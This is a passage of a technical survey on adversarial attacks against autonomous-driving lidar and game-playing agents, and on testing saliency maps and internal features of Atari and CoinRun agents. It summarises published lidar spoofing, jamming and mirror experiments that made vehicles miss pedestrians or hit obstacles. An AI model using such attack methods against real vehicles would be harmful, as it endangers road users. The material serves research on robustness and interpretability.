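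In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported the first test on a vehicle controlled by driving software. A small vehicle running Autoware, another open-source driving system, normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car. When the researchers disrupted its lidar, it drove into the mock car at 5 km/h. In another test, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there while the attack continued.

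The same researchers ran tests at up to 60 km/h but measured only detection. No driving software controlled the car, and the pedestrian stood beside the lane. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which the researchers give as the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the same detector found the pedestrian every time at 20 to 30 metres. A second attack, tested with a different lidar and detector, succeeded about 50% of the time at that distance. But that detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without interference, so the result is weak evidence that the second attack had any effect there.

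A high-speed collision is plausible given the two sets of tests, but nobody demonstrated one. The vehicle that hit the mock car also relied on lidar to detect obstacles. Sato and colleagues note that robotaxi companies may have their own countermeasures, and that cameras or radar could reduce the danger but not remove it.

Mirrors, like lasers, can distort lidar data. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes tests on a Kia Soul running Autoware, in which reflections from mirrors caused detection errors that led to unsafe planning and control. Because the mirrors emit nothing, these tests are closer than laser experiments to an ordinary encounter with a reflective surface.

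*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that existing defences against jamming don't prevent serious failures such as missed pedestrians. Jamming turns the lidar points into nearly random noise, and software cannot recover the original scene from the points alone. But Sato and colleagues expect that a car could recognise from the distinctive random pattern that its lidar had become unreliable, and slow down even without knowing where the pedestrian was.

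### Small pixel changes in Atari games

Researchers can control experiments on game-playing agents much more tightly, because they can alter the exact numbers the network receives. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used three training algorithms to train agents to play the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders from the screen. For each frame, they calculated which small change to the pixels would make the agent least likely to choose its preferred action. This calculation is closely related to the one used to make a simple saliency map.

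Changing each pixel by no more than 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 often cut the agent's score by half or more. Ordinary digital images store brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the altered frame in that format would erase the changes. Changes designed for one agent also lowered the scores of separately trained agents, though usually by less.

When Huang and colleagues allowed large changes to a few pixels, the most damaging change to one frame of Pong added a fake ball below the real one. The agent then missed the real ball. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) later found that changing 0.01% of the input substantially worsened the play of all four agents tested on Breakout.

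The fake ball seems to cause a spurious detection, because an agent that registered it might move its paddle to the wrong place. The invisible changes are harder to interpret, because they might disturb the network's estimate of the ball's position, or leave that estimate intact and directly make the network more likely to choose a bad move. These agents are end-to-end networks with no readable scene description, and a lower score is consistent with either explanation.

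### An opponent that wins by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied agents that controlled simulated robots and received the true positions of their own and their opponent's joints instead of camera images. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while another humanoid tries to block it. The researchers kept a trained runner fixed and trained a new blocker to beat it, using less than 3% as much training as the runner had received.

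The new blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in contorted positions, and the runner often fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers "masked" the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. The table gives the share of games each blocker won.

| Blocker | Victim that sees the blocker | Masked victim |
|---|---|---|
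| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The victim did better against a normal blocker when it could see its opponent, but against the adversarial blocker, being unable to see it raised the victim's win rate from 14% to 99%. The adversarial blocker behaved the same way whether or not the victim could see it, so it was winning because its posture affected the victim's choices, not because it got in the way.

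This is a policy error by the definitions used here, because the victim received an accurate description of its opponent and still acted badly. Oracle substitution would change nothing, since the victim's input was already the true scene. The masked victim played better with a false picture of the scene because that picture kept it within situations its policy could handle.

The victim's internal activity differed greatly from its activity against normal opponents, so some layer of the network may have represented the blocker badly. But the fault lay in how the network used correct information, so better sensors would not have helped. An agent that learns from images could have the same fault, which would be easy to mistake for a failure to see.

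Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain the result. Training the runner further against a mixture of the adversarial and normal blockers cut the adversarial blocker's win rate to around 10%, but made the runner somewhat worse against the normal one. A new adversary then beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original runner, this time by tripping it.

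### What attacks reveal about ordinary failures

Attacks are limited as diagnostic tests because they search for the worst possible input, which a system may never meet on an ordinary road or in an ordinary game. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) found crafted changes about ten times as effective as random noise. Random opponents hardly ever beat the runner, and lidar points in simple shapes did not fool Apollo. An attack's 75% success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often a system will fail without an attacker.

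An experiment that plants false objects or hides real ones can reveal a mechanism that also causes ordinary failures. Apollo lost information about height even when nobody was interfering with its lidar. A sign-recognition system that stores a planted sign for a minute could store an accidental misreading for just as long. The planner's response is also informative, because a planner that receives only a list of objects cannot distinguish a planted obstacle from one detected by mistake. Cars also brake for nonexistent obstacles that nobody planted.

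This reply is more convincing for some experiments than for others. A projected pedestrian resembles the pictures of people on advertisements that cars pass, and mirrors resemble reflective surfaces on ordinary streets. The invisible pixel changes in Atari have no everyday counterpart. They show that the network's decisions can depend on details irrelevant to the game, but not that those details cause its normal mistakes.

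Gleave and colleagues suggest using adversarial opponents to find unexpected failures even where a real attacker is unlikely. An opponent trained to win can find a weakness that ordinary play would rarely expose. Researchers can then look for milder versions of that situation, much as robot researchers now move or replace objects in a scene to see which changes disrupt a task.

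## Saliency maps for Atari agents and the experiments that tested them, 2018 to 2025

Although crafted pixel changes can ruin an Atari agent's play, they reveal little about what the agent relies on in an ordinary game. Saliency maps seemed to show this, but conclusions drawn from the maps often failed when researchers later altered the games to test them. One such conclusion is that a Pong agent sees the ball and uses it to choose its moves, because its map is brightest around the ball.

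### Blurring the screen patch by patch

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made saliency maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the agent's outputs changed. Their agents output a value estimate and a score for each available action. The network calculated the probability of choosing each action from these scores.

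Let I be the current frame, B a blurred copy of it, and M a mask whose values are close to 1 at the chosen point and fade to 0 around it. The altered frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + B × M,

where × multiplies matching pixels. The network then processes both frames. If zₐ and z′ₐ are its scores for action a with the original and altered frames, and V and V′ are its value estimates, the saliency of the chosen point is

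½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)² for the policy, and

½ (V − V′)² for the value function.

Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 256 blurs for an 80-by-80-pixel frame. A blur over the ball in Pong spreads out the ball's pixels, so the network has less information about where the ball is. A grey square would also hide the ball, but the square's edges and colour might themselves affect the network.

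The older approach, gradient or Jacobian saliency, calculates the derivative ∂z/∂x of an output z with respect to each pixel x, as described earlier. This is quick to compute, but a derivative describes only tiny changes, and those changes may lead to images that the game could never show. A variant, integrated gradients, adds up the derivatives along a path from a baseline image to the real one. Greydanus and colleagues found gradient maps of Atari agents generally poor and hard to interpret. Researchers still use them, for example in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), which maps the policy and value function of agents playing Starpilot.

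### What the maps suggested

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. Greydanus and colleagues concluded from the saliency maps that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this one predictable opponent. From watching it play, they had first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, blurring anything except the agent's own paddle, even the ball, made little difference. After the kill shot, only the ball was salient.

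The ball's saliency may also have been low because these agents had a memory of earlier frames, and the blur affected only the current frame. If an agent's memory already indicates where the ball is heading, the agent may not need to detect it in that frame. Greydanus and colleagues recognised that memory mattered, and in a preliminary test they weakened the agent's memory signals by 1% and found that its policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle.

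In Space Invaders, an alien became salient before the agent shot at it, first in the policy map and then in the value map. The researchers inferred that the agent picked out individual targets instead of spraying shots at dense groups. In Breakout, strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. The far left of the wall abruptly became salient in the value map and stayed so for about 70 frames, although the researchers had expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. They interpreted this change as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

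The maps also helped to diagnose weak agents. In Ms Pac-Man, blurring the ghosts that hunt the player had little effect on several partly trained agents. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that an agent received zero, not a penalty, when a ghost caught it. Training had given the agents little reason to avoid ghosts, so seeing them more clearly would probably not have helped.

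### Agents that read the answer off the screen

To test the maps against a known answer, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert agent in all three games. For some agents, "hint pixels" at the top of each frame encoded the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random values there, so they had to use the game itself. After training, all the agents matched or exceeded human scores. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart from their play, but the difference was clear in the saliency maps.

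The researchers then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched a hint-pixel agent and a control agent play Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and judged which had the more robust strategy.

| Judged more robust | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 11 | 18 |
| Hint-pixel agent | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

Without the maps, 21 students said that agent relied mainly on the ball, but after seeing them, 21 correctly said it relied mainly on the hint pixels.

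The maps helped, but 13 students still did not pick the control agent. Everyone saw the videos without maps first, so some of the improvement may have come from watching them a second time. The task also suited saliency maps unusually well. The hint pixels lay in their own strip of the screen, so viewers could answer correctly just by knowing which part of the screen the agent used. It is harder to find out how an agent uses an object that should matter, such as the ball.

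### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims, across 11 papers, that cited saliency maps of game-playing agents as evidence. All 46 treated salient areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three claims had more direct experimental support.

One claim was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. Misclassifying the diver would be a perception error, but the saliency map could show at most that the diver's pixels affected the agent's output. The agent might have recognized the diver correctly and fired anyway.

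Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own in Toybox, a version of Atari games whose internal state experimenters can edit. Blurring changes only the picture, but when an experimenter moves an object by editing the state, the game redraws the screen without a smear. They made gradient, blur and object maps for the same edited games. To make an object map, they covered a whole object with the background colour and measured the change in the agent's output.

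In Breakout, the researchers tested whether the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. They reasoned that if it had, a tunnel should be about equally salient wherever it was. They shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored them, and in some versions moved the ball and paddle too. The tunnel's saliency depended heavily on its location, falling when the bricks moved left and rising when they moved right. The maps therefore did not support the claim that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, though it may still have aimed at them in the places where it usually dug them. The researchers did not measure where the agent sent the ball after these changes.

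In Amidar, the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The agent's saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score to follow a familiar route, since the game is deterministic and a given score could indicate how far along the route it was. They tried freezing the displayed score, replacing it with random numbers, resetting it to zero at intervals, and making it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, typically because it died early. The score's saliency, however, followed almost the same pattern over time in each case, so the maps could not have been used to predict which change would reduce the reward most.

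The remaining hypothesis was that the Amidar agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies, as suggested by the greater saliency of enemies close to the player. The object maps showed no consistent relationship between saliency and distance. In the blur maps, nearer enemies were slightly more salient during ordinary play, with correlations between saliency and distance of −0.19 to −0.32. These correlations shrank to between −0.13 and 0.13 when the researchers moved the enemies, so distance was not the main cause of the pattern in ordinary play.

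The experiments supported none of the three hypotheses as stated. The one about the score came closest, since altering the score did harm the agent's play. The saliency map had suggested testing the score, but the evidence came from the experiment. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore possible explanations, not to establish them.

### Why a salient region may not explain the action

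Part of the problem is that, under the formula above, a region can be bright on the map without affecting the agent's action, or dim even though it decides the action. Suppose an agent gives three actions scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a blur raises them to 3, 2 and 1. The saliency is ½ × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, but the agent's choice is unaffected, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Now suppose the scores are 1.1, 1.0 and 0, and a blur changes them to 1.0, 1.1 and 0. The saliency is only 0.01, but the agent now prefers a different action.

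Blurring one patch at a time can also miss information that appears twice on the screen. If the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong are always at the same height, blurring one may barely change the agent's output because the other remains visible. Low saliency would then be poor evidence that the agent ignores the blurred object.

Even when a region affects the action, the map doesn't show what information the network takes from it. A Pong agent might use the ball's pixels to work out exactly where the ball is, or only to detect that a rally is in progress.

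### The Pong agent that follows the wrong paddle

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear example of this problem in Pong, using agents whose decisions people can read. The agents received a list of objects and positions from the console's memory instead of pixels, calculated relations such as the distance between two objects, and chose an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This shortcut works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball. In recorded play, the correlation between the height of the ball and the height of that paddle was 0.996.

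*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) suggested that Pong agents use the opponent's paddle as an extra clue. Its agents often scored the full 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training against an opponent that always tracked the ball. Against an opponent that tracked the ball only part of the time, an agent could not get above 15 points after 10,000 rounds.

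To test whether ordinary pixel-based agents used the same shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the pixel-based agents and the agents with object lists fell to the level of random play. In another version, the "lazy enemy", the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent hits it back. This is the better-controlled test, because every object stays visible and the agent's task is no harder.

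In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran the lazy-enemy test on agents trained with six algorithms. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21.

| Training algorithm | Original Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents lost heavily. The IMPALA agent kept most of its score, although it was weaker than most in the original game. Saliency maps had not revealed the weakness. For PPO and DQN agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents were playing properly.

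For the agents with object lists, this was a policy error, because they had the ball's correct coordinates but based their moves on the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list and trained new agents, which played well both in the original game and against the invisible opponent. They averaged 17.5 in the original game, compared with 17.2 for agents that had the full list. Withholding correct information made the agents more reliable, as it did for the masked runner in the experiment by Gleave and colleagues.

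The evidence about pixel-based agents is less direct. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reported that a PPO agent trained on the original game scored 16.0 there and −12.6 against the lazy enemy, while one trained against the lazy enemy scored 18.1. The same kind of network can therefore extract the ball's position from the screen when training requires it. This makes a failure to use the ball the more likely explanation for the original agent too. But a network that could always follow the paddle may never have learned to locate the ball precisely. If so, the agent also had a perception error that training did not correct. Measuring how accurately the network's internal activity encodes the ball's position would help settle the question.

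Unreliable perception may also have encouraged the shortcut. The ball flickers on the Atari screen, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle was the steadier signal. They call the result goal misgeneralisation, although an agent that can't return the ball is not competently pursuing any goal.

### Easier games that agents lose

The lazy enemy comes from HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 alterations that recolour, move or remove objects by editing the console's memory. Blüml and colleagues focused on changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder. To check this, they had more than 120 people practise an original game and then play both versions. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of 15 games.

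The agents mostly did worse when the games were changed. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the C51 agent's score fell from 32 to 0 when all the cars stood still. In Boxing, the six agents' scores fell from between 77 and 99 to between −7 and −1 when the player's figure turned red.

Agents that received objects instead of raw pixels help separate perception errors from policy errors. Changes of colour hardly affected them, but most changes to gameplay still caused large drops in performance. The pixel-based agents' losses after recolouring therefore look like perception errors, while those after gameplay changes look more like policy errors. This comparison resembles oracle substitution but is less exact, because the researchers trained a separate agent for each kind of input, so the policy changed along with the perception.

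Policies can also learn to tolerate some perception errors. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on object lists that omitted 5% of detections and misplaced objects by a few pixels. In eight of nine games, all except Kangaroo, these agents did about as well as agents trained on accurate lists.

### VisionMask and the measurement of faithfulness

Researchers call an attribution faithful if it identifies the information that drives the network's output. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), Zuo, Khan and colleagues trained a separate network, VisionMask, to produce faithful saliency maps. For each possible action, VisionMask gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. Pixels with high values stay visible, and the rest fade into a plain background. The agent, whose network stays fixed, then processes the masked image. Training adjusts VisionMask so that the visible part leads the agent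 to the action it originally chose, while the hidden part alone makes all actions equally likely. A size penalty discourages masks that leave the whole screen visible.

Zuo and colleagues measured faithfulness in three ways. Accuracy is the share of frames in which the agent chooses the same action from the masked image as from the full one. The deletion test removes pixels in order from most to least salient, and the insertion test adds them in the same order. With a faithful map, the probability of the chosen action falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion. The table compares the accuracy of VisionMask with that of the blur method from Greydanus and colleagues.

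| Environment | Blur method | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 16.9% | 95.9% |
| Enduro | 27.4% | 98.7% |
| Seaquest | 44.6% | 99.6% |
| Ms Pac-Man | 46.1% | 98.7% |
| VizDoom | 75.2% | 87.8% |
| Highway driving | 92.7% | 98.1% |

VisionMask also beat all five comparison methods on insertion and deletion, except for deletion in Super Mario Bros. But it is trained to produce masks that preserve the agent's choice, which is almost exactly what the accuracy score measures, while Greydanus and colleagues did not design their maps to serve as masks. The agent may also be responding to the mask itself, as it might to a badly erased shadow.

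*Disentangling Where and When* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the insertion score favours larger masks when their values are close to 0 or 1, while the deletion score does not. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another way to test saliency maps, in which researchers randomise the agent's network layer by layer and redraw the map each time. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network had learned.

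A mask could score high on faithfulness and still not reveal the Pong shortcut. If it left the ball and both paddles visible, it could preserve every action without showing which object the agent followed. Zuo and colleagues tested six environments, but Pong was not one of them. They also showed maps to 63 people, and over 89% found them helpful for understanding the agent's decisions. That survey measured whether people felt helped, whereas answers in the hint-pixel study could be marked right or wrong.

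VisionMask is more informative when it guides a further experiment. In one Super Mario Bros frame, it highlighted a piranha plant as the reason Mario moved left. When the researchers erased the plant, the agent chose to jump right. The plant therefore affected the decision, but a few chosen examples don't show how often such tests succeed.

Methods from 2026 apply similar techniques to robots. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) blurs random combinations of image patches and measures how much the robot's intended movement changes. Blurring several patches together can reveal information that appears in more than one place, which blurring a single patch may miss. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) makes its maps from gradients, then checks them by masking or restoring parts of the image and measuring the change in movement.

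All these checks are indirect, because nobody has a complete account of how a trained network reaches its decisions. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, propose testing attribution methods on a system that people fully understand. They rebuilt the Atari console in software that can calculate gradients through every step from the joystick to the screen. The software exactly reproduces all 64 games in their test set. Researchers can compare an attribution with the console's known workings, but Maier and colleagues have so far done this only in a small qualitative study. A method that fails on the console would be hard to trust on an agent, but one that passes could still fail on a trained network, which works very differently.

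## Hidden obstacles and false detections in a CoinRun agent, 2020

In 2020, a group of researchers trained an agent to play the platform game CoinRun and studied what its network detected internally, rather than relying only on saliency maps of the screen. They found a layer that responded separately to different kinds of object, such as coins and enemies. By measuring how much each object raised or lowered the agent's estimate of success, they traced some of its failures to objects that had disappeared from view. They also found two moments when the network detected an object that was not there. They then tested their explanation by editing the network's weights. Few claims based on Atari saliency maps had been tested this way.

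### The game and the agent

In CoinRun, the player's figure runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin at the far right. It must avoid stationary buzzsaws, enemies that move left and right, and chasms with lava at the bottom. Boxes are harmless, and the figure can pass or land on them. The game generates each level at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one route. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the game first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number and size of a level's sections and how often obstacles appear.

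At each step the agent received one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on its figure. A still image doesn't show movement, so the game painted two small squares in the top left corner, whose shades showed the figure's horizontal and vertical velocity. Agents can also learn the game from several recent frames or with a network that has memory, but *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that they learn fastest with the painted squares. The researchers chose a network without memory so that they would only have to explain one image at a time, but this choice also caused many of the agent's failures.

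The network output a probability for each of nine actions and a value estimate. The only reward was a fixed bonus for collecting the coin. The value was therefore the estimated probability of completing the level, multiplied by 0.999 for each remaining step. A coin that the agent was certain to reach in 50 steps would be worth 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, of the bonus.

After about 2 billion steps of training, the agent failed on around 1 in 200 levels. In one test of 10,000 levels, it failed on 0.73%, or about 1 in 140.

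### Dividing the value among objects

The researchers applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. They chose the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, because they found the others much harder to interpret.

Let x be the image, A(x) the activity it produces in the chosen layer, and F the rest of the network, so that the value is V(x) = F(A(x)). The attribution is

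A(x) × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα,

where × multiplies matching entries. In words, the method scales the layer's activity up from zero to its actual level, averages the value's sensitivity to each activation along the way, and multiplies that average by the activation. The resulting parts sum to V(x) − F(0), where F(0) is the value the network would output if the layer were silent.

Suppose the layer held only two numbers, c for a coin and b for a buzzsaw, and the rest of the network calculated F = 0.80 + 0.10c − 0.05b². In a frame with c = 1 and b = 2, the value is 0.80 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.70. A simpler method would multiply each activation by the sensitivity at that point. It would attribute 0.10 to the coin and −0.40 to the buzzsaw, a total of −0.30, although the value is only 0.10 below F(0). The error arises because the sensitivity to b grows as b grows. Integrated gradients uses the average sensitivity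 to b, which is half its final level, and so attributes −0.20 to the buzzsaw. The total is then −0.10, as it should be. (The researchers approximated the average with ten points, from α = 0.1 to α = 1. In this example that would give −0.22, so in practice the sum is only approximate.)

The real layer had 32 channels, each recording one pattern across the image. The researchers grouped them using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few fixed profiles. Each row of the table was one position in one image, and each column was a channel. The method can't handle negative numbers, so they put the positive and negative attributions in separate rows.

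For example, suppose three positions have attributions of these sizes:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Position B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Position C | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Two profiles reproduce the whole table. The profile (2, 1, 0) appears with strength 0.10 at A and 0.05 at B, and (0, 0, 1) appears with strength 0.10 at C. If A and B contain buzzsaws and C contains a coin, the profiles can be named after those objects. The researchers called their profiles features and named each one by looking at the image patches where it was strongest. Most features were close to a single channel.

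They then replayed the agent's games with coloured circles over the objects, each circle sized by the object's effect on the value. The effects were highly concentrated. In one frame, ten combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80% of the total effect.

The feature names can be misleading. The feature named "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" often responded to platforms without buzzsaws, although every patch chosen to illustrate it showed a buzzsaw. The coin feature also responded to the painted velocity square when the agent was moving right at full speed, so its activity could indicate either a coin or speed, depending on where in the image it occurred.

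The sign of an attribution could also be misleading. Coins usually raised the value and enemies usually lowered it, but in one frame the buzzsaw feature had a positive effect at one position and a negative effect right beside it. The researchers suspected that correlations in the game caused this. For instance, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Subtracting 1 for the wall wouldn't mean that the network treated walls as dangerous.

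### Three failures, step by step

In one failure, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw from view while the agent was in mid-air. The agent steered too far to the right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it.

Occlusion caused this perception error. The buzzsaw had been visible before the enemy covered it, so the agent needed a way to remember its position rather than a better detector.

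In another failure, the agent was standing on a box and pressed down to delay a jump, which works if it has just pressed up. But pressing down on a box makes the agent step down, and it stepped onto an enemy. This looks like a policy error, since nothing suggests that the enemy or the box was out of view, but memory may have played a part. In CoinRun, pressing up causes a jump only when the agent next chooses a different action, and the image doesn't show which button it pressed last, so a single frame may not be enough to tell what pressing down will do.

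In a third case, the agent was jumping towards a platform when the platform moved below the image, and the agent didn't move far enough right to land on it. This was again a failure of memory, although nothing blocked the view. A taller image would have kept the platform in sight, but it wouldn't have revealed the buzzsaw behind the enemy.

These diagnoses are plausible but incomplete. The agent chose its actions at random according to the probabilities its network produced, and the researchers noted that unlucky choices often contributed to failures. One replay can't show how much the hidden buzzsaw raised the risk of a collision. A direct test would be to draw the buzzsaw in front of the enemy, repeat the jump many times and compare the number of collisions.

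The attributions also explained the value estimate rather than the agent's movements, which came from the other output. The two outputs shared every layer except the last, so the same object features fed both, but an object could affect one more than the other. The researchers described their examples as cherry-picked. They reported that missing memory often caused failures, but did not say what share of failures it caused.

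### A false coin and a false buzzsaw

To find errors that didn't end in failure, the researchers looked for surprises. They used the generalised advantage estimate, a quantity that the training algorithm already calculates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. It starts from the surprise at each step,

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ,

where rₜ is the reward, Vₜ is the value estimate at step t, and γ is the discount of 0.999. The advantage adds later surprises with decreasing weight:

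δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, with λ = 0.95.

An unusually high or low result means that something unexpected happened or that the value estimate was wrong. The researchers inspected the frames with these results to see which explanation applied.

The value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step when the network mistook a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin. The size of the jump fits this mistake. If success were certain, a value of 95% would correspond to a coin about 51 steps away, and 98% to one about 20 steps away.

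In another frame, the value fell from 94% to 85% for a single step. The network mistook the agent, a grey-blue figure crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. The image also contained a real buzzsaw, but the attribution to the agent was larger.

The advantage calculation is well suited to catching such brief errors. Suppose the value returns to its previous level after one step, and ignore the small discount. The false coin produces a surprise of +0.03 when it appears and −0.03 when it disappears. One step before the error, the two surprises nearly cancel, giving an advantage of 0.03 − 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0015. In the frame with the error, only the second surprise remains, so the advantage is −0.03. The same calculation gives +0.09 for the false buzzsaw. The search would miss a false detection that affected the agent's actions but not its value estimate. It found only a couple of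 cases, which is little evidence of how common false detections were.

Both cases fit the definition of a spurious detection. The evidence for the false coin is better than a bright patch on a saliency map, because the attribution passed through a feature that normally responded to coins and so indicated what the network had registered as well as where. The evidence for the false buzzsaw is weaker. In that frame most features had large positive and negative attributions, and a significant part of the total lay outside the named features. The researchers had no good explanation for this, though they noted that attribution can behave strangely when the network outputs extreme values. Recolouring the figure and running the frame again would show whether its appearance caused the drop.

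Neither error affected the agent's behaviour, and the researchers attributed this to both errors being brief. The agent's lack of memory probably helped, because a false detection could not last longer than the image that caused it. In the commercial cars that remembered road signs, it could. The agent also didn't use the value estimate to choose its actions, so even a longer error in that estimate would have been harmless unless the action probabilities changed too.

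### Making the agent blind to one object

If a feature really detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into them and leave its other abilities intact. To test this, the researchers edited the weights of the next layer. Let v be the direction in the layer's activity that corresponds to the feature. The matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part of any activity that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers built P into the weights, so the next layer no longer received that feature. Because most features were close to a single channel, this was almost the same as cutting the connections from one channel.

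They made one edit to the agent for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left, and tested each version on 10,000 levels. They also tested the unedited agent in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. The table shows the percentage of levels that ended in failure, by cause.

| Test | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
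| Edited for buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited for enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Buzzsaw failures rose about 34-fold after the first edit, while failures from other causes hardly changed. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction after the agent first meets them. These results are stronger evidence than the replays. The researchers found the features by studying the value estimate, but the edits changed the agent's behavior, so the features must also have influenced its actions.

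The edit raised buzzsaw failures by 12.39 percentage points, to 12.76%, while making buzzsaws invisible raised them by 31.83 points, to 32.20%. The edit therefore had only about 39% of the effect of complete blindness, which shows that the explanation was incomplete. With 10,000 levels in each test, chance cannot plausibly account for the difference. The researchers had left out the shortcuts between layers that many similar networks have, so all visual information had to pass through the layer they studied. Because the edit removed the buzzsaw feature entirely, the agent's remaining ability to avoid buzzsaws must have come through other channels in that layer. The researchers repeated the procedure to find those channels, but never got beyond about 50% blindness without harming other abilities.

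The 39% doesn't measure how much of the network's information about buzzsaws the feature carried. If two channels each carried enough information to avoid an obstacle, cutting only one would cause no failures, even though the network normally used both.

A different agent showed similar redundancy. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that guided a mouse through mazes containing cheese. They found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese's position. Raising a single activation in one of these channels often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. To compare edits, they calculated the average probability of each move along the direct path to a target square. In small mazes with no cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving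 the actual cheese had a larger effect, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. In both studies, changing the object itself had a larger effect than changing the features found to represent it.

*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, describes replacing a CoinRun agent's internal response to buzzsaws with its response to boxes. The draft reports that the agent then jumped onto buzzsaws more often, but gives no figures.

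### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers noticed that the most interpretable layer responded to objects and their positions, both of which CoinRun randomises. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to detect these using memorised arrangements of colour. Its rules are simple and fixed, and the later layers mixed objects together in ways that were hard to follow. From this the researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training situations vary enough at that level.

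The researchers reasoned that a network can memorise a few training levels, but must learn features that also work in new levels if it is trained on many. They expected the "if" half of the hypothesis to hold only as a tendency, because a network won't learn a feature for objects that don't matter to the task, even if those objects are varied.

To test the idea, the researchers trained two agents on each of seven sets of levels, which ranged in size from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two of the researchers then scored eight features from each agent, judging whether each feature responded consistently to the same objects and had a sensible effect on the value. The table shows averages of their published results.

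| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
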